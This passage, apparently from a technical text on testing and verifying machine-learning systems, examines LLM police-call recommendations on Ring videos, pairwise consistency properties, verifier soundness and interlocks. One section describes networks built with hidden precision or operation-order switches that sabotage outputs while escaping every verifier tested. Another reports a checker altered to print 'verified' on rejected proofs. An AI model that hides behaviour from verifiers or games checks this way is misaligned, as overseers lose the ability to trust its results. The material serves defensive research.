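Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) put both kinds of question to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*. Newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras had shared in 2019, each showing one person near a home. Paid annotators labelled 365 of the videos (39%) as showing an actual or attempted theft or break-in. In the others, the person waited at the door, left at once or talked to the resident.

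Each model received up to ten frames from a video and one question, either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" The researchers asked each question three times per video, for 2,784 answers per model and question:

| Model | Question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Crime | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4 | Police | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
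| Gemini | Crime | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini | Police | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude | Crime | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude | Police | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, yet it recommended calling the police 46% of the time. Comparing the recommendations with the annotators' labels gives the following rates of "call the police":

| Model | Videos without a crime | Videos with a crime |
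|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (refusals excluded) | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini | 38.5% | 57.9% |
| Claude | 43.0% | 46.6% |

Claude's advice hardly depended on whether there was a crime. Jain and colleagues report a statistically significant difference for all three models, but their test seems to treat the three runs on each video as independent. In their regression, which allows for the runs being related, Claude's difference is 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.2, so it could easily be chance. Gemini recommended calling the police more often for people who came to the door and left at once (65%) than for home break-ins (57%).

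The models' recommendations also seemed to vary with the neighborhood, although the questions didn't mention it. After the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend the police in neighborhoods with more white residents. When the white share was 20 percentage points higher, the likelihood of recommending the police was about six points lower for GPT-4 and three for Gemini. But when a video did show a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white neighborhoods (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%). GPT-4 refused four in five of the police questions, so its result is based only on the remaining fifth.

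The evidence of bias against minority neighborhoods in this study is mixed. Skin tone had little effect, except that Gemini answered yes less often and gave more ambiguous answers about people with darker skin.

### A property over two runs

R1 suggests a property for these models:

*For all videos v, if the model answers "no" to the crime question about v, it does not answer "yes" to the police question about v.*

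Each run in the Ring study answered only one question, so showing a violation of this property takes two runs on the same video. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use the term k-safety for properties that require comparing k runs. For example, a single run can show that a model violates the rule "A person with no income should be denied a loan." Checking that an applicant who is denied a loan would also be denied with a lower income requires comparing two runs, so that rule is a 2-safety property.

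The tool Nomos tests such properties. The user writes conditions on the inputs, code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. Nomos then generates sets of inputs and records those whose outputs break the condition.

Testing on pairs doesn't require labelled recordings. To measure R2, someone has to know that the yard was empty, whereas a contradiction is visible from the two answers alone. The owner can therefore test on every recording the camera has ever made, and the usual sample-size bounds apply if the recordings are independent. But a model can be consistent and wrong, as these invented answers show:

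| Recording | Intruder? | Sound the siren? | Pair property |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person climbing the fence | yes | yes | holds |
| A large dog | yes | yes | holds, despite the false alarm |
| A person crouching in a thick coat | no | no | holds, despite the miss |
| A branch in the wind | no | yes | broken |

Jain and colleagues report that all three models broke the property, but not how often. The published totals put limits on the number. For people waiting at the door, Claude answered "no" to the crime question 589 times and "yes" to the police question 424 times. There were 912 pairs of runs, so at least 101 must have combined the two answers. Including the other activities raises this minimum to 106. Gemini answered "no" to the crime question 266 times, so it can't have broken the property more often than that. Most of its other answers were similar to "it depends", which the property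 doesn't cover.

A stricter version forbids recommending the police unless the model answers "yes" to the crime question. This is closer to R1, where anything other than a detection counts as "not D". All 1,284 of Gemini's recommendations violate the stricter version, as do at least 900 of Claude's 1,237 and 99 of GPT-4's 109.

Chance can also produce a contradiction, because a model may answer the same question differently the second time. In the Ring study, repeated answers about the same video disagreed 0.8% of the time for GPT-4, 5.4% for Claude and 9.9% for Gemini. Gemini's rate is too low to explain its totals, but chance could explain individual pairs.

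Christakis and colleagues account for randomness by repeating runs. In one example, a program lands a simulated spacecraft, and lowering the ground should not reduce the number of successful landings. They run ten games from each starting position, using matching random numbers, and compare the totals. Because the property compares 20 runs, it is a 20-safety property. The yard's owner could ask each question ten times and count a violation only when at least nine answers to one question are that there is no intruder and at least nine answers to another are to sound the siren.

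The owner should also vary the wording. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes models that give contradictory moral judgments when a question changes slightly.

If the owner asks both questions in a single run, the property becomes an ordinary requirement on a single output, and a coded rule placed after the model can enforce it. The answers would probably also agree more often, because the model would have the first answer in its context when it generates the second. This would not make the first answer more accurate.

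Some comparisons are hard to turn into pairs of inputs that differ in only one way. A fairness test on a table of personal data can change one person's ethnicity and nothing else. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody can change the racial makeup of a neighborhood in a video by itself, because it varies with things like income and home prices.

### When calling without a crime is reasonable

One objection to the property is that people sensibly call the police when no crime is happening, for example when a small child is alone on a road at night. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) lists many emergencies that involve no crime, including falls, seizures and floods. Some of these need an ambulance or firefighters, but a model that recommends calling the police about the child is not making a mistake.

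The property should then list the acceptable reasons:

*If the model, asked separately, reports no crime, no attempted crime and nobody in danger, it does not recommend calling the police.*

This property links four runs, one for each possible reason and one for the recommendation. The list of reasons needs to be chosen carefully, because a vague reason could justify almost any call. In one answer in the Ring study, Gemini recommended calling the police about someone who had come to the door and left, partly because the person was "looking around suspiciously". The property would permit that answer if the list included "suspicious behavior".

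Uncertainty is a harder problem. Someone trying the handle of a car door may be a thief or may have mistaken the car for their own. A model could reasonably report no clear crime and still recommend a call, if the chance of a theft is high enough. The system's owner could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and forbid the recommendation when the probability is below some limit. But the probabilities would then need checking against labelled recordings, and the test's main advantage is that it doesn't need them.

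This objection justifies only some of the answers in the Ring study. Calling the police might be warranted when a person runs from a door, but Claude recommended it in 46% of its answers about people who just waited at the door, and Gemini did in 27%. Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call nearly as often, but they didn't ask residents the same questions.

### Tests of newer models

Many surveillance tests check only whether a model describes the scene correctly. The prompts in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025), for instance, have a model describe a clip or choose a label such as "burglary" or "normal", but not recommend an action.

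Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartHome-Bench*, asked models whether 1,203 home-camera videos showed anything abnormal. Without further guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 81% of the abnormal videos, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 41% of the normal ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged about 6% of the normal videos but missed 74% of the abnormal ones. The label "abnormal" was loose, and covered events that few owners would want to set off a siren, such as a cat alone outdoors.

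Choi and colleagues tested 17 models on pairs of similar-looking images, one of an emergency and one of a safe scene, such as resuscitation of a person and practice on a mannequin. Depending on the model, between 31% and 96% of the safe scenes were called dangerous, and all 17 models were wrong about the same seven. The researchers then told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only for a clear and immediate risk. False alarms fell and missed emergencies rose, much as they would with a higher τ.

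By 2026, the best models had become much better at choosing a response. Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHome*, tested 32 models on clips that owners of Wyze cameras had posted online. In 171 of the questions, the model had to choose the right response for the homeowner from four options, and sometimes the right response was to do nothing. Other questions asked about details such as the order of events:

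| Model | Right response | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.5% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.5% | 65.7% |

The improvement is large, and Wang and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so the newest ones might do even better at a higher one. But GPT-6 Astra and two Gemini models helped draft the questions, which may have favored models from the same families. The results also don't separate needless calls from missed emergencies, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate. People tend to post clips in which something happened, while most of the yard camera's footage is uneventful.

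Wang and colleagues scored each question separately, so a model could get full marks for a recommendation that contradicts its description of the clip. None of these newer tests includes both of the Ring study's questions about the same videos for a current model, so we don't know how often the best models still contradict themselves this way, though probably less often than in 2024.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, did test pairs of answers, on three smaller open models. They made 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is red in only one of them. They asked each model whether a request was safe given the image and, separately, whether it could see the hazard. The models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases, but correctly reported the hazard in 61 of them. This is the opposite of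 Gemini's behavior in the Ring study. For the yard, it would mean reporting an intruder but leaving the siren off, which R1 allows but R3 does not.

Because the models are open, the researchers could also trace the failure inside them. Information about the hazard was getting lost between the image part of the network's input and the text that follows it. Strengthening that connection corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards. This repair doesn't prove that the models are safe, but it shows that engineers can sometimes find the cause of a contradiction as well as count how often it occurs.

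A model can also satisfy the pair property while describing something that never happened. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) had several AI systems list the events in 27 recordings from British police body cameras. For the system that did best on most measures, 13.6% of the reported events had no support in the recording. The test set is small and contains mostly serious incidents, so the rate on ordinary footage could be different. If the yard's model reported an intruder who wasn't there and sounded the siren, its two answers would agree, and only someone who checked the recording would find the error.

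## What to do with a pass, a failure or no answer

If a verifier reports that the yard's classifier satisfies its property, someone should review what the proof covers and what could be wrong with it before the owner relies on the result. The reviewer can use past mistakes as a guide to what to look for.

### Could the property be empty?

A property can pass because the situation it describes never arises, as in some of Kresse and colleagues' proofs. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes research by Beer and colleagues, who found that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now routinely check for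 vacuous passes.

The check replaces one part of the formula with "true" and then with "false", as *LASA* (2025) explains. If the system passes both times, that part has no effect on the result. For example, R1 is "not D implies not A". With "false" in place of D, it becomes "the siren never sounds". A working siren fails because it sometimes sounds, but the dead siren with the cut wire passes. The dead siren also passes with "true" in place of D, so the check shows that detections make no difference. An engineer who forgot to write R3 could discover the dead siren this way if the model includes the cut wire.

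### How much of real operation does the region cover?

A property may apply to some inputs but to very few of the inputs that occur in practice. Flood and colleagues proved a property for benign traffic, but it covered only 2.2% of the benign connections in their test data.

The yard's owner can measure coverage by counting how many recorded readings fall inside the region. Suppose 95% (an invented figure) of a year's empty-yard readings have motion of at most 0.4 and warmth of at most 0.3. The proof for calm nights then leaves out about 26,000 readings. These have the most motion or warmth, so they are the most likely to cause false alarms. Covering 95% of readings could therefore rule out far fewer than 95% of the false alarms.

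### Does the deployed network compute the same thing?

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula computed with exact numbers. But a computer rounds its results, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the answer.

Suppose an engineer simplifies the retrained classifier so that its score is h₁ alone, ReLU(m + w − 0.5), with the threshold still at 0.3. On windy nights, motion goes up to 0.5 and warmth up to 0.3. In exact arithmetic, the highest possible score is 0.3, which is not above the threshold, so the property holds. But a program that uses standard 64-bit numbers and works from left to right computes 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.5 as 0.30000000000000004, which counts as a detection, so the siren can sound. If the program subtracts 0.5 from the motion before adding the warmth, it gets 0.3, which is not a detection. With 32-bit numbers, neither order gives a detection.

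An attacker could use such differences to hide behavior from a verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built switches into a network that reads handwritten digits. One switch computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 with 64-bit numbers but 0 with 32-bit numbers, which can't store 2²⁴ + 1. The result determines whether the network behaves normally or gives wrong answers. The network was right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another network had a switch that depended on the order of additions. On the same graphics processor, that network was right 98.11% of the time when it processed ten images at once and 0.11% when it processed them singly.

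All ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested missed both the precision switch and the best-hidden order switch. These networks are malicious by design, though, and the best-hidden switch didn't activate in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. In an honestly trained network, differences in precision and order of operations usually change the output very little. Proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.59 for a threshold of 0.6, would probably allow for those changes. To protect against a hidden switch as well, the researchers suggest running the network in a fixed environment and having the verifier follow the same precision and order of operations.

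Engineers could instead verify the code that runs the network. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers don't scale well to large networks.

### Could the verifier be wrong?

In the 2023 verifier competition, Marabou reported proofs for every task in a benchmark of vision transformers. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No tool had found a counterexample in that benchmark, so the other results did not contradict Marabou's.

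*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers for such errors. It contains 26 networks trained to have 206 known counterexamples, designed to escape the quick searches that most verifiers run first. A verifier that reports a proof where one of these counterexamples exists must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and another established verifier, NeuralSAT.

A counterexample is easy to check, but a report that none exists needs other evidence. Some verifiers supply this evidence as a certificate. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a certificate as a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits and ends each branch with a short proof that the branch contains no counterexample.

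The calm yard provides an example of such a short proof. When both units are on, the score is 1.5m + 0.5w − 0.5, where motion (m) is at most 0.4 and warmth (w) is at most 0.3. The certificate for this case is the pair of numbers 1.5 and 0.5. A checking program multiplies the limit on motion by 1.5 and the limit on warmth by 0.5, then adds the results to get 1.5m + 0.5w ≤ 0.75. The score is therefore at most 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.3. The checking program can be short because it doesn't have to search for anything.

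Rounding can still cause errors in the checker. Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have written a more reliable checker in Imandra, a language designed for proofs about programs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates made of exact fractions.

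Checkers can have other bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for general-purpose solvers. The project found soundness defects in five solvers, including the widely used z3, and in three existing proof checkers. It also found a gap in the verification of one of its own checkers. A deliberately altered version that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof still passed verification until the project extended the property being verified to cover the printed answer.

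### Is the property enough for the whole system?

Reluplex's proofs about the ACAS Xu prototype cover only individual advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the whole system prevents collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that immediately follows every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

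They worked backward from near collisions, in which the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. For each, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and checked, by running the networks, whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

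The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the starting positions on the original system, without rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In one case, the system commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was slow and there was not enough time. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the system turned the aircraft back into that path when it should have done nothing.

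These results concern an early prototype, but they show why an engineer should check the whole loop under ideal assumptions before adding sensor noise and slow pilots. Better sensors won't fix a system that fails under ideal assumptions.

### Is the counterexample realistic?

When a verifier reports a failure, the engineer should first run the deployed system on the counterexample, because rounding can produce counterexamples that aren't real. The competition's organizers had to change their rules for this reason. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, the counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the specified region, and the organizers ran the network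 on it themselves.

The engineer must also judge whether the input could occur and whether the network's answer to it is wrong. Afzal (2026) studied the second question in *From Counterexamples to Confidence*. On one network for handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 695 images. By the thesis's manual count, the network's answer was defensible for 79 of them (11%), as when an altered 0 looked like a 6. (The thesis gives the rate as 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts.) For small color photos, the answer was defensible for 35 of 615 (6%).

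Afzal then changed the property to let the network give any label that at least three of nine other classifiers chose for the original image. The verifier still found counterexamples for 682 images, and only 22 of these were defensible. Only 13 more images passed than before. So when an engineer dismisses a counterexample as meaningless, the verifier should run again with that kind of input excluded, because a genuine counterexample may be nearby.

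Afzal also proposes ignoring counterexamples in which the network has low confidence. One network classified an altered picture of a horse as a deer with only 24% confidence, and the property passed once the verifier ignored wrong answers below 80%. Ignoring them makes sense for an alarm only if the decision rule ignores them too. If the siren sounds at every score above τ, a wrong score just above τ causes a false alarm just as a much higher one does.

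### Changing the requirement, the conditions or the network

Sometimes a realistic counterexample shows that the requirement is wrong, as when R1 forbade the siren's hold time. Correcting the requirement takes little work, but the engineer must be able to explain why the behavior is acceptable.

Narrowing the operating conditions can rule out most of the situations a system was designed for. Bak and Tran proved the aircraft system safe when its own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. The networks were designed for speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, so the restriction excludes more than four-fifths of that range. An aircraft would have to fly at about 680 miles an hour or more, which few drones can do. At 964 feet per second, just below the limit, Bak and Tran found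 a near collision in the original system.

Retraining keeps the operating conditions and changes the network. The wildfire team uses counterexamples to choose new training data. Another approach turns the property itself into a penalty, or loss, which the training program tries to reduce. "The score is at most 0.3" becomes:

penalty = max(score − 0.3, 0)

The windy-yard counterexample scores 0.4, which gives a penalty of 0.1. The training program searches the region for the reading with the largest penalty, and then adjusts the weights to reduce both this penalty and the usual errors on labelled recordings. *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) compares several ways to translate longer formulas. In one of them, DL2, "and" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication.

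Flinkow presented early results for a network that identifies the visible faces of a die. The network must never report two faces that are on opposite sides:

| Training | Accuracy | Property proved, changes up to 4/255 | Property proved, changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 25.9% | 0% |
| DL2 penalty | 86.0% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Penalty based on signal temporal logic | 79.9% | 98.5% | 1.8% |
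| Flinkow's new penalty | 77.5% | 100% | 92.7% |

The DL2 penalty falls to zero as soon as the property holds, so it doesn't reward any margin beyond that. Flinkow's penalty continues to reward a larger margin, which probably explains why so many more proofs succeed. But accuracy is 8.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training. For an alarm, that could mean more misses, more false alarms or both, so the engineer would have to measure the two separately.

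An engineer can also repair the network by changing a few weights directly. This is quick, but it can affect how the network classifies inputs it used to get right. The next table compares some quick fixes for the windy yard, using two people in thick coats. One has motion 0.6 and the other 0.55, and both have warmth 0.1. As before, the numbers are invented.

| Change | Empty yard in wind | Person with motion 0.6 | Person with motion 0.55 |
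|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4, false alarm | 0.45, detected | 0.375, detected |
| Set the second unit's weight to 0 | 0.3, no detection | 0.2, missed | 0.15, missed |
| Raise τ to 0.4 | 0.4, no detection | 0.45, detected | 0.375, missed |
| Turn the alarm off in wind | No detection | Missed in wind | Missed in wind |

In exact arithmetic, both the weight change and the higher threshold make the property true for every reading from the windy yard, so the verifier would accept either. But the weight change produces the simplified network that sounded the siren because of rounding, and it also makes the network miss both people. After any repair, the engineer should therefore test the network again on recordings of real people.

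### Enforcing the rule outside the network

Another option is to leave the network alone and have a simpler component block forbidden actions. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built one for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software, which nobody has proved safe, relies on estimates from a laser scanner. A separate program monitors the same scanner and issues a stop order if an obstacle comes within 5 centimeters. A relay program passes speed commands from the navigation software to the wheels, but sends a speed of zero instead when there is a stop order.

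The stop program has only one rule, so a model checker could explore all its behavior. The researchers proved that whenever the program believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. They also proved that the relay sends a speed of zero when there is a stop order and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. In laboratory tests, they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the stop program intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software.

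The proofs have several gaps:

- The requirement was to stop immediately, but the model checker doesn't support time limits, so the proof only establishes "eventually". A robot that stopped after hitting a wall would satisfy it.
- The stop program adds the belief that the robot has stopped right after it sends the order, so the proof doesn't show that the wheels have stopped.
- The proof about the relay covers a model of it written in the language Dafny, while the robot runs Python code. Dafny also relies on z3, one of the solvers in which Philipp reported defects.
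- The navigation software and the stop program share one scanner and one computer. If the scanner misses a thin pipe, both programs miss it.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing time limit and the shared hardware, and they aim to separate the two systems completely. They also point out that stopping doesn't always make the robot safe, because it might stop beside a hazard.

### An interlock for the yard

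The yard's equivalent would be a small circuit that connects the siren only if the last three readings include a detection. This interlock would guarantee the repaired version of R1 whatever the decision rule does. For example, it would have kept the siren silent when the owner armed the system the evening after an alarm and the rule's old counter was still running.

The interlock can't guarantee R2, because it receives the same D as the decision rule. When the original classifier gives the dog a score of 0.7, the interlock treats that as a valid detection and connects the siren. To prevent this false alarm, the interlock needs information of its own. Suppose the owner installs a light beam one meter above the ground, just inside the fence, and the interlock requires both a detection and a broken beam:

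| Event | Interlock using D only | Interlock using D and the beam |
|---|---|---|
| A bug triggers the siren in an empty yard, with no detection | Silent | Silent |
| A dog gets in under the beam and the classifier detects it | Siren, false alarm | Silent |
| A person climbs the fence and the classifier detects them | Siren | Siren |
| A person crawls under the beam and the classifier detects them | Siren | Silent, miss |

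The beam prevents the dog's false alarm but causes a new miss. Even the second interlock doesn't prove R2, since a large bird could break the beam while the classifier mistakes a shadow for a person. If the classifier catches 90% of intruders, the beam catches 95% and their misses are independent, both will detect only 85.5% of intruders. Kapoor and colleagues warn that adding detectors to check a system can introduce new errors, including badly set thresholds.

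### What standards accept as evidence

In aviation, DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify the claim that the method never reports a false property as true, and must state and justify its assumptions. They still have to run tests on the actual hardware. The supplement predates the use of trained networks in such systems, and it assumes that engineers can trace each part of the code to a requirement, which they can't do for a network's weights.

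A proof about a short stop program fits these conditions much better than a proof about a network. Benjumea and colleagues also cite IEEE 7009-2024, a standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, to support their approach. Neither standard would let the yard's owner treat a proof about recorded pictures as proof that the siren never sounds in an empty yard.

### When the verifier runs out of time

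A timeout doesn't count as even a weak pass. The verifier competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for a timeout and −150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

Smaller regions and simpler networks both make an answer more likely. Afzal ran α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits, allowing each brightness value to change by up to 0.03 or 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1:

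| Layers | Largest change | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 30% | 70% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 10% | 89% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 17% | 63% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 12% | 60% | 28% |

With the smaller region, every network had fewer timeouts and more proofs. The simplest network had very few timeouts, but most of its answers were counterexamples. An engineer who simplifies a network may therefore get a clear answer but not a better alarm.

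An engineer can also divide a region into parts and run the verifier on each. If it proves the requirement for four of five parts, only the fifth still needs testing. Recordings from the empty yard are the best source of test cases, because the sensors may rarely produce readings picked at random from the region.

Measurement can then put an upper bound on how often failures occur, but it can't rule them out. Bak and Tran also tested the aircraft system with random simulations. When the two aircraft were closing in height as well as distance, batches of 1.5 million encounters averaged 0.07 near collisions each, so most batches had none. By the 3/n rule, a batch without a near collision supports a rate below two in a million. That bound is correct for these simulations, since the measured rate was about one in 21 million. But an engineer who ran only one batch would probably not have discovered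 that near collisions were possible.
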